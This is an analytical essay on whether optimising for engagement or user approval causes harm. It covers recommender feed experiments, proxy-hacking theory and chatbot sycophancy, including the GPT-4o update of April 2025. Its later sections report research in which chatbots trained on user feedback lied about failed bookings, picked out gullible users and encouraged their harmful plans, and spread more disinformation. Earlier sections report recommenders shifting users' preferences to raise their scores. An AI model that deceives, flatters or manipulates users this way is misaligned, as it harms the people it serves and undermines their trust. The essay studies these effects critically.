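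Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using another kind of data, such as surveys that ask people how they feel about the time they just spent. Surveys produce far less data than behaviour does, but a platform could use them to check whether users who have longer sessions are happier. Without such a check, the platform in the table would see engagement climb as it made its content more moreish, until its users quit "cold turkey".

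Engagement can rise because people act on impulse, but also because they need longer to get what they came for, as when a series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough. A language tutor that stretched out its lessons would raise engagement in the same way.

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, adds a reason to expect systems to favour impulse. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less between people, so they are easier to predict. A model trained to predict behaviour will therefore learn more about quick reactions than about considered judgements. Lerman also describes an experiment, MusicLab, in which a site ranked unknown songs by downloads. Songs that were popular early rose in the ranking and drew still more downloads, and their quality, which the researchers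 measured separately, was a poor predictor of their success. The site had no personalised feed, but its ranking still made downloads a less reliable proxy for quality.

### Raising the score by changing the people

The examples so far involve users with fixed preferences. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a system scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. Most developers want only the better predictions, but both count equally towards the score.

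Whether a system learns to change its users depends partly on how its developers train it. Training a system only on the next click doesn't reward it for changing users in ways that raise later clicks, so the incentive to do so stays hidden. Krueger and colleagues exposed this incentive by adding a second layer of training. They ran 20 copies of a recommender in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. A copy that had happened to make its users more predictable scored better and was more likely to be kept.

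Krueger and colleagues tested this on a simulated news site, where seeing a story at the top of the page increased a reader's interest in similar stories, and readers drifted away if the top stories bored them. The recommenders with the extra layer predicted clicks more accurately, but they also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. They caused more change than ordinary recommenders of equal accuracy only when accuracy was above 60 per cent, which suggests that less accurate systems could not exploit the incentive. Because the researchers designed the site so that readers could change, the experiment can't show how large the effect is on real people.

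The result is a problem for classifying systems by objective, because accuracy was the measure of success throughout and only the training method changed. A/B tests that run for several weeks also add a second layer of selection, so they could expose the same incentive.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of optimising recommendations over a longer period. They simulated users whose preferences drift towards whatever they expect to see, and who behave more predictably with some preferences than with others. One recommender maximised engagement with the next item. Another used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to maximise engagement over a series of items. A third did the same, but its objective also gave weight to the preferences users started with and those they would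 have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Engagement | The same choices, valued by users' original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-horizon | **7.49** | −0.08 |
| Long-horizon, with the added terms | 5.28 | **6.21** |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement by shifting users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Their eventual choices were worth nothing by their original preferences. The short-sighted system also shifted users' preferences, but less. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulating users would increase engagement, and they say that this isn't true of every real setting.

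It's also unclear which preferences should count, since people change their minds for good reasons too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways to define a good outcome when a system can influence what people want. Each definition either permits some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

### Can designers find a safe proxy?

Perhaps a careful designer could choose a proxy that leaves things out but never misleads. Skalse and colleagues give this idea an exact form. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. J₁(π) is the average total reward that the policy earns under the true objective, and J₂(π) is what it earns under the proxy. The pair of objectives is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

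J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, switching from π′ to π raises the proxy but worsens the true outcome. The catalogue above is hackable because filling every slot with type A instead of type B yields more minutes but less benefit.

Some incomplete proxies are unhackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the robot gets a point each for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen, the proxy is unhackable, since a higher score never means fewer clean rooms. If it gets a point only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both other rooms.

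The robot can only clean a room or not clean it. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can instead choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies the same way as the true objective, or if one of the two is indifferent between all policies. Roughly, a system that can adjust its probabilities can trade a little of one outcome for a little of another. If the proxy and the true objective give those outcomes even slightly different relative weights, some trade will raise the proxy and lower the true objective. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy.

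If the system has a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy exists, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects. The same paper extends the theory to systems that plan with an imperfect model of how the world responds. When the range of policies is large, such a model will almost always rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the system has exactly the right objective, so a regulator who checked only the objective would miss the error.

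These theorems are easy to overstate because a proxy counts as hackable if it merely could mislead. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict. Under it, a dishwashing robot's proxy would be hackable if the robot could, in principle, solve climate change instead of washing up. Nearly every real objective is hackable in this sense, including harmless ones, so a law could not use the definition to sort dangerous systems from safe ones. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers should limit optimisation or the range of possible behaviour, and test the trained system before they release it.

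*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking closer to what a regulator might use. The proxy must correlate with the true objective under some baseline behaviour, such as ordinary human driving, and reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy makes the true outcome worse than under the baseline. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. The *Correlated Proxies* definition also requires someone to choose the baseline and measure the true outcome.

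### Where the arguments fail

Maximising a proxy is harmless, or even useful, when the proxy tracks welfare well. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement leaves users nearly as well off as they could be. *Take Goodhart Seriously* makes the same point statistically, noting that an extremely high score may come from real value or from error in the proxy. If extreme values are more common than extreme errors, selecting the top scores keeps working. As extreme errors become more common, further selection becomes useless and then harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formally defines such outcomes, which range from the true goal rising to its maximum along with the proxy to the true goal falling to its minimum.

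Weak optimisation can help even when the proxy is flawed. Suppose a different catalogue is 50 per cent filler (1 minute of attention, benefit 0), 40 per cent good items (2 minutes, benefit +2) and 10 per cent harmful but absorbing items (3 minutes, benefit −1). Attention and benefit are positively correlated because filler is both short and worthless. The system again fills each of ten slots with the most engaging of several random draws.

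| Draws per slot | Minutes of attention | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | +7.0 |
| 2 | 19.4 | **+9.3** |
| 4 | 22.8 | +8.4 |
| 10 | 26.5 | +0.4 |
| 20 | 28.8 | −6.4 |

Selecting on a proxy removes filler at first, but picks out harmful items as the selection gets stronger. A company that tested its system with two draws per slot would have good evidence that its proxy worked, but would be wrong to expect the same proxy to work at twenty draws. X's feed chooses from about 1,700 candidate posts, so its optimisation is weak only if its predictions are poor.

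The harm is also limited if users can leave. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a platform can take away all of a user's benefit but can't push it below zero, because the user would quit. This protection depends on users being able to judge in advance whether a visit will leave them worse off. It is weaker for children than for adults, and it doesn't protect people who are harmed by the system but never use it.

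Finally, a constraint can stop the optimiser from reaching the harmful outcomes. If at least five of the ten slots in the two-type catalogue had to be type B, maximising attention would give 25 minutes and a benefit of +5, the same as random choice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the machine must hold every omitted attribute at its starting level, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. But someone has to know what the omitted attributes are. They also consider letting the person revise the proxy at regular intervals. If the machine wastes nothing, a proxy made of the attributes that currently matter most will improve welfare, at least for small changes, and the person can then choose a new proxy.

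### Why the field still affects the size of the harm

Relabelling the catalogue changed nothing because the benefits were fixed numbers. In real life, the labels affect the benefits. A chatbot's flattery might hold someone's attention equally well whether it praises their poem or their plan to stop taking heart medication. The user would be a little embarrassed over the poem but could die from stopping the medication.

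In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the objective determines which attributes the system neglects, and the field of use largely determines how far those attributes can fall. A shopper with a spending limit can lose only so much money. Health can fall much further, and some losses are permanent. Chang treats irreversible loss separately, as something objectives tend to omit.

The field also affects whether the protections work. An adult can delete a video app, but a pupil can't easily abandon a tutor that the school has assigned, and a job applicant never chose the software that ranks applications. Hospitals have professionals who may catch a bad recommendation, but nobody is there to catch one from a companion app used alone at night. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) provides a scale for rating how large an impact would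 be, and separately proposes measuring how well a system's behaviour matches its designers' goals.

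## What happens when a feed's objective is changed and its use stays the same?

If the strong form of the criticism is right, changing only what a platform's feed maximises should noticeably change the harm. Researchers can test this on social media by randomly giving some users a different ranking while the platform, the audience and the stated purpose stay the same. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them comes from the ranking or from chance. Comparing heavy users with light users can't isolate the ranking's effect, because heavy users may have been lonelier or angrier to begin with.

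Few of the experiments simply replace one objective with another. Many compare a platform's ranking with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. On X, the ranked feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so switching feeds changes the pool of posts as well as their order. Other experiments keep the platform's ranking but move one kind of post up or down, which in effect adds a term to the objective.

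### What an engagement ranking selects

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; final version in PNAS Nexus, 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter, now X, in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users, who each installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown the user, and covered the page so that the user couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

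The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations. A standard deviation reflects how much a measure normally varies. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Author's hostility to political opponents | Not asked | +0.24 |
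| Reader's opinion of their own political opponents | Not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

All these differences are statistically significant. The engagement ranking also selected sadder and more anxious tweets, and readers reported feeling slightly happier as well as angrier. Milli and colleagues got similar results when they had the language model GPT-4 label the same tweets, so the findings probably don't depend on participants misreading the tweets' tone. But this kind of audit records reactions to single tweets on one occasion, so it can't measure the effects of reading such tweets for months.

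Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a later experiment in which William Brady and colleagues built three feeds for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply the ranking. They randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to use one of the feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed maximised predicted engagement and one was chronological. The third demoted toxic posts and people who post extremely often, and favoured constructive dialogue. Because the researchers wrote the ranking software, they knew each feed's objective and didn't have to infer it.

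*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* reports that the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by up to about 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it, compared with the chronological feed. An online summary of the paper gives increases of about 5 and 23 per cent for the whole category of posts that express emotion, moralise or set groups against each other. Users of the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share significantly differently.

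X's ranked feed also shows less news than its chronological feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts that several hundred users would have seen in each feed in the summer of 2023. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. Posts from news organisations were 58 per cent less common in the ranked feed, while posts from political activists were 27 per cent more common. Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts about 3 per cent more common.

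That political tilt may not result from the engagement objective. The earlier *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* found that Twitter amplified messages from far-left accounts by about 22 per cent for far-left participants who followed them. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their own results depend on the period and on the preferences of the platform's owner. Two feeds could therefore both maximise engagement but favour different parties.

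Facebook changed its objective in 2018, when it gave more weight to comments and reactions in the name of "meaningful social interactions". The company presented these as deeper forms of engagement, so it was replacing one proxy with another that it hoped was closer to what people value. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found that posts about political opponents were particularly likely to attract comments and reactions, especially the angry-face reaction. They suggest that the change may have promoted hostility. This is plausible, but they did not compare feeds before and after the change.

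### What users say they want

Twitter's internal tests had shown that users spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed than with the chronological one. If behaviour reveals what people want, users wanted the engagement feed. But when Milli and colleagues asked users about individual tweets, the users only slightly preferred the engagement feed's tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed.

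Milli and colleagues then built another feed for each participant, using the ten tweets that the person most wanted to see out of the twenty or so already collected. This changed almost nothing but the objective, because the tweets were chosen from a fixed pool by a different score. The new feed contained less anger, sadness and partisanship than the engagement feed, and made readers feel better.

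The new feed did this mostly by dropping tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own party fell, but hostility towards the opposing party stayed about the same. The new feed also didn't change how readers felt about either party, compared with the engagement feed. Stated preference is also a proxy, and it leaves out the interests of people whom the user enjoys seeing attacked.

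A small adjustment largely solved this problem. Participants could give only three answers ("yes", "indifferent" and "no"), so many tweets tied. When Milli and colleagues broke ties by whether a tweet expressed hostility to opponents, instead of at random, the feed showed much less hostility without showing more tweets from the reader's own side. Both versions had only about twenty tweets to choose from, and Twitter's engagement ranking had selected half of them. A platform with thousands of candidate posts might find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome.

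In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the same gap with 715 American users of X. They labelled the values expressed in posts and examined which posts the ranking amplified. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the researchers found that the feed prioritised engagement and showed users more of what they hate. It showed more of these posts to Democrats, for reasons that remain unclear.

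Making a feed less hostile doesn't have to make it less enjoyable. In the Bluesky experiment, after the election, people whose feed pushed down toxic posts enjoyed the platform more than people with the engagement feed.

### Feelings about political opponents

Affective polarisation is dislike of people in the other party, as distinct from disagreement about policy. Political scientists often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards a group from 0 to 100 degrees.

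In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether hostile posts affect this rating. *Science* published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 American X users who saw a fair amount of politics in their feeds. A browser extension sent the posts in each person's feed to a language model, which checked the political ones for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or for undemocratic practices, and flagged those that expressed at least four.

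After three days without any change, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others. Control groups kept their usual feeds. The results after a week were:

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People in the experiment, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to flagged posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
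| Anger while scrolling, on a 100-point scale | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling, on a 100-point scale | −3.7 | +4.4 |

About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few can have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The effect on warmth is real but imprecisely estimated, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 4.1 degrees for the group that saw fewer hostile posts. The effects on anger and sadness appeared in surveys inside the feed but not in the questionnaire at the end.

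Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) equates two degrees with about three years of change in American attitudes. The comparison helps show the size of the effect, but the national trend has lasted for decades, and nobody measured whether participants still felt warmer a month later.

This experiment shows that hostile posts affect people, but not, by itself, that an engagement objective puts those posts in their feeds. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that flagged posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones. On this evidence, engagement ranking might spread hostility mainly by spreading political posts. However, Milli and colleagues had found that the political tweets Twitter selected were more hostile than those in the chronological feed.

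A larger experiment tested several alternative objectives for longer. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three of the entries and added two methods of their own. They then altered the feeds of desktop users on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months from September 2024, and analysed 9,386 people. The new methods were:

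- Favour constructive posts, for instance those that show compassion or curiosity.
- Favour constructive posts and push down toxic ones.
- Replace political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes about the parties.
- Replace political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats would probably value.
- Add news from credible sources across the political spectrum.

Together these methods reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. Adding news had a significant effect when tested alone, as did demoting toxic posts while favouring constructive ones. Favouring constructive posts without demoting toxic ones did not have a significant effect.

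An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is tiny, and the statistical evidence for it is moderate. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, so if the new rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, chance would produce at least one result at this level of significance about 40 per cent of the time. But the estimates for all five methods were in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect with different software.

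Under the new rankings, participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues don't know why this content had that effect, but suggest that bad news is depressing and that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted. A regulator who wanted feeds to serve users would have to decide whether a slightly less pleasant and slightly less divisive feed is an improvement.

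### Why did turning the ranking off do so little?

The experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election seem to contradict the critics. Guess and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, which owns both platforms, gave some users a chronological feed. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary, this changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Other experiments on Meta's platforms that reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources also left attitudes unchanged.

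*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* later questioned the comparison, pointing out that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. It argues that these changes systematically reduced misinformation and that Guess and colleagues did not account for them. If this is right, the ranked feed was not Facebook's ordinary one for part of the study, which makes the study weaker evidence about ordinary engagement ranking, particularly about misinformation. The criticism doesn't show that attitudes would have changed under the ordinary ranking. The emergency changes also suggest that a feed's objective matters, since Facebook made them because it expected them to reduce harm.

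Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation, based on their experiment with 4,965 American X users. In 2023, about a quarter of participants were already using X's chronological feed and the rest used the ranked one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, so they could measure the effects of turning the ranking both on and off. The table gives their estimates in standard deviations, with significant ones in bold.

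| Outcome | Ranking turned on | Ranking turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | **+0.14** | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | **+0.12** | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

People who began using the ranked feed became more conservative on several questions. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky. They also began following more conservative activists. People who left the ranked feed kept following the accounts they had found through it, so their chronological feeds still carried much of the same material. An experiment that only turns the ranking off, as Meta's did, would miss this kind of effect.

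The explanation is plausible but not proved. Only 1,206 participants had started with the chronological feed. Because they had chosen it deliberately, they may react to new material differently from people who never changed the default. Whether a shift in political opinion counts as harm is a matter of judgement, although these users had not asked for the feed to change their opinions.

The strength of the treatment probably matters as well. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine-tenths of the most hostile political posts from the top of people's feeds. A chronological feed shows the latest posts from the accounts a user follows, whether or not they are hostile. It removes the engagement objective without adding one that protects anything in particular. A law based only on whether a feed maximises engagement would miss this distinction.

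Leaving a platform altogether seems to have more effect than changing its feed. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. Deactivation removes the ranking, the followed accounts and the arguments in the comments together, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the effect. But it suggests that part of the harm comes from using social media at all, whatever the feed maximises.

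Larooij and Törnberg's 2025 simulation supports that suggestion, because polarised networks formed among its simulated users without any engagement ranking. It shows that engagement ranking isn't necessary for polarised networks if users behave as the model assumes. It can't establish that real users behave that way, or how much worse engagement ranking makes things on a real platform.

In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) review behavioural research and conclude that the average person sees less false or inflammatory content than commentators assume. They also conclude that public debate exaggerates how much of this content algorithms deliver and how far social media has caused problems such as polarisation. These conclusions are compatible with the reranking experiments, because a feed can have a measurable effect of one or two degrees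 without being a primary cause of polarisation.

### Time, compulsive use and wellbeing

Changing the ranking also changes engagement, though not always in the expected direction. The new rankings that Stray and colleagues tested cut active time by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but raised it by 19 seconds on X. These changes are small, given that people in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment kept X's feed open for an average of 44 minutes a day. Still, the increase on X suggests that a platform can pursue engagement without maximising it, and that a less divisive feed need not reduce the time users spend there.

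The evidence from X is somewhat inconsistent. In the 2024 version of their study, Piccardi and colleagues found that moving hostile posts had no significant effect on time spent or likes. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the published version, reports that people with fewer hostile posts in their feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

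Compulsive use, meaning use that people can't control even when they want to stop, is different from time spent. None of the experiments above reports results on compulsive use, so the evidence comes mostly from other kinds of research.

*Addictive online design* (2026), a review by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers design meant to capture attention and maximise engagement, the business model behind it, the psychology that makes it effective, and what is known about possible remedies. It treats problematic use and harm to wellbeing as potential results of such design, and discusses gaps in the evidence and points of debate.

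Much of that debate is about cause. Lerman notes that meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) consistently find poorer mental health among heavier users of digital platforms, but that researchers still disagree about whether the platforms are responsible. Unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones for comfort, or trouble at home could cause both the unhappiness and the scrolling. Even if social media does cause some of the harm, a correlation with total use can't separate the effect of the ranking from that of bullying, lost sleep or comparison with friends' holiday photos.

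The experiments can separate the effect of the ranking from these other causes, and they haven't found an effect on wellbeing. Stray and colleagues detected none after several months, and Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change when they turned X's ranking on or off. Moving hostile posts changed people's moods only while they were scrolling.

These null results are weak evidence about the fourteen-year-old who is still watching harmless clips at three in the morning. Milli, Piccardi, Stray and their colleagues all recruited adults and altered or recorded feeds on computers, while most people use social media on phones. Their alternative rankings mostly targeted political hostility, which has no obvious connection with when people go to sleep. A direct test would randomly assign teenagers to short-video feeds that maximise either watch time or how worthwhile the teenagers consider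 that time, and then measure their sleep for several months. It would need a platform's help, parents' consent and an ethics committee's approval for the watch-time group.

### Which outcomes respond to the objective?

Changing a feed's objective most clearly affects what people see. Engagement ranking put more anger at the top of the feed on Twitter. It also showed people more outrage on Bluesky, and more activists and fewer news organisations on X. Changing the objective also affects people's immediate feelings, though less strongly.

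Changing a feed's objective affects attitudes only weakly, and the effect depends on what replaces engagement. Warmth towards political opponents rose by a degree or two when researchers demoted hostile posts, but switching to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on it. Opinions on current events changed when people started using X's ranking and didn't change back when they stopped. Studies have found no measurable change in party loyalty or general wellbeing. No experiment has yet shown whether changing the objective affects compulsive use.

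This pattern partly supports the strong form of the criticism. A regulator who knew only that two products were social media feeds could not predict how much outrage each would show. Knowing their objectives would help with that, but it would help much less in predicting how the feeds' adult users would feel about life six months later.

The estimates for attitudes may be too low, because each experiment changed the feeds of a few thousand people and left everyone else's unchanged, so a politician who gained followers by insulting opponents had no reason to write differently. Milli and colleagues point out that even a chronological feed contains posts that people wrote to do well under engagement ranking, from accounts that the ranking helped users discover. Stray and colleagues expect a change across a whole platform to have a larger effect, since journalists, politicians and other prominent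 users would then have a reason to post more constructively. A platform could test that prediction by changing the ranking for everyone in one country and leaving it unchanged in another, which a browser extension can't do.

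## Does training chatbots on user approval cause similar harms?

Developers can shape a chatbot's replies by rewarding the ones people like, even though a chatbot has no feed to rank. Critics worry that this teaches sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users even when that is inaccurate or against their interests. To support this concern, they have to show both that rewarding approval changes what a chatbot writes and that the changed replies leave people worse off. Most studies test only one of these claims.

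### How approval enters a chatbot

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models behind ChatGPT. The process works roughly like this:

1. Developers take a base model, which has learned to predict text, and train it on good replies that people or other models have written.
2. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt. Several reward signals score each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.
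3. Staff run the new model through standard tests and chat with it to see how it behaves.
4. A small number of users try it in an A/B test. The company looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between replies shown side by side, and their patterns of use.
5. The company decides whether to release the model.

Approval serves as a reward in step 2, where some ratings come from paid raters and others from users' clicks, which cost the company nothing. In steps 4 and 5, it helps decide which version of the model is kept but doesn't train it. Return visits can matter in the same way. According to OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly.

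As with the reply weight in X's feed, changing the weight on one reward signal can change which chatbot response scores highest. A candid response may outscore a flattering one when user approval has little weight, but score lower when approval has more. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for what went wrong in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

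The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of memory and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The standard tests looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response more, and its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. They changed its standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about a day.

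This update is the closest equivalent to a feed experiment on a major chatbot, because the objective changed while the product and its stated purpose stayed the same. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so checking only the rules would not have revealed the problem. The update is weaker evidence about cause than the feed experiments, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and did not report what happened when it removed the thumbs-up signal alone. OpenAI also did not estimate how many people the update had harmed.

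OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction would be a better proxy, though still a proxy. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

### Learning which users to mislead

Six months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had tested such training on simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and after each round the researchers trained the chatbot on that feedback.

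They used four kinds of conversation, and the chatbot learned a different bad habit in each:

- **Therapy.** It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent.
- **Booking.** When the booking software failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- **Advice.** It left out the drawbacks of a harmful act that the user was considering.
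- **Politics.** It agreed strongly with the user's opinion, however extreme.

In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users exploitable. These users rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Each conversation began with background about the user, which might suggest that the person was gullible or independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the background and encouraged their harmful plans, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. This still happened when the background did not describe the exploitable users as gullible.

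Training favoured treating the groups differently because that earned the chatbot more approval than treating everyone alike. The difference in treatment also made the harm hard to find. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2 per cent exploitable users scored about the same as it had before training.

Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little to stop the behaviour in therapy conversations, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but not reliably. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead.

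Williams and colleagues designed the rewards so that harmful replies would sometimes score highest. Their experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit users who reward such replies, but not how many real people would do so. They concede that the advice set-up is unrealistic, but argue that the result matters if even a small minority of users give this kind of feedback.

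### The same pressure in sales, elections and social media

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, come closest to testing the claim that one objective causes similar harm in different fields. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience with sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign speeches for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each of the three settings had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

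For each product description, biography or article, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, each chose the one they would buy from, vote for or "like". The researchers then trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers instructed the models throughout to stay faithful to the source text.

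El and Zou's headline figures are a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. Some pairs combine results from different training runs, such as Llama's gain in votes and Qwen's rise in disinformation. The table pairs results from the same model, using the training that included comments. The gains are percentage points above an even split in contests against the untrained model.

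| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** gain | +0.5 | +5.9 |
| Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| **Elections:** gain | +3.0 | +4.9 |
| Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist language | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| **Social media:** gain | +7.5 | +2.4 |
| Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

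Nine of the ten rates of bad behaviour rose. The type of bad behaviour also matched the field. One trained model made up a silicone material for a watch case, and another attacked the "radical progressive left" on a candidate's behalf. These results are roughly what the strong form of the criticism predicts.

The effects are smaller and less consistent than the headline percentage makes them look. The 188.6 per cent rise is from about 17 messages in a thousand to 48. Llama's misrepresentation hardly changed. El and Zou ran the check three times, and two of the runs gave 2.54 per cent both before and after training. Llama's disinformation on social media fell. Qwen barely improved at selling but misrepresented products more often, so success and deception did not always rise together.

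The checks were also crude. A message counted as disinformation if it contained any figure missing from the source, so they flagged a post that gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78. When El and Zou replaced the audience's biographies with simple demographic profiles, populist language still rose by an average of 19 per cent and misrepresentation by an average of 18 per cent. Disinformation in campaign speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

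Only one test of success involved real people. They preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 choices, or 56 per cent, close to the simulated result. This supports the simulation as a guide to what sells, but it doesn't show that people preferred the descriptions because they were deceptive. The simulated audience included fictional characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and its members could not return a product or leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented facts, which would reduce the problem.

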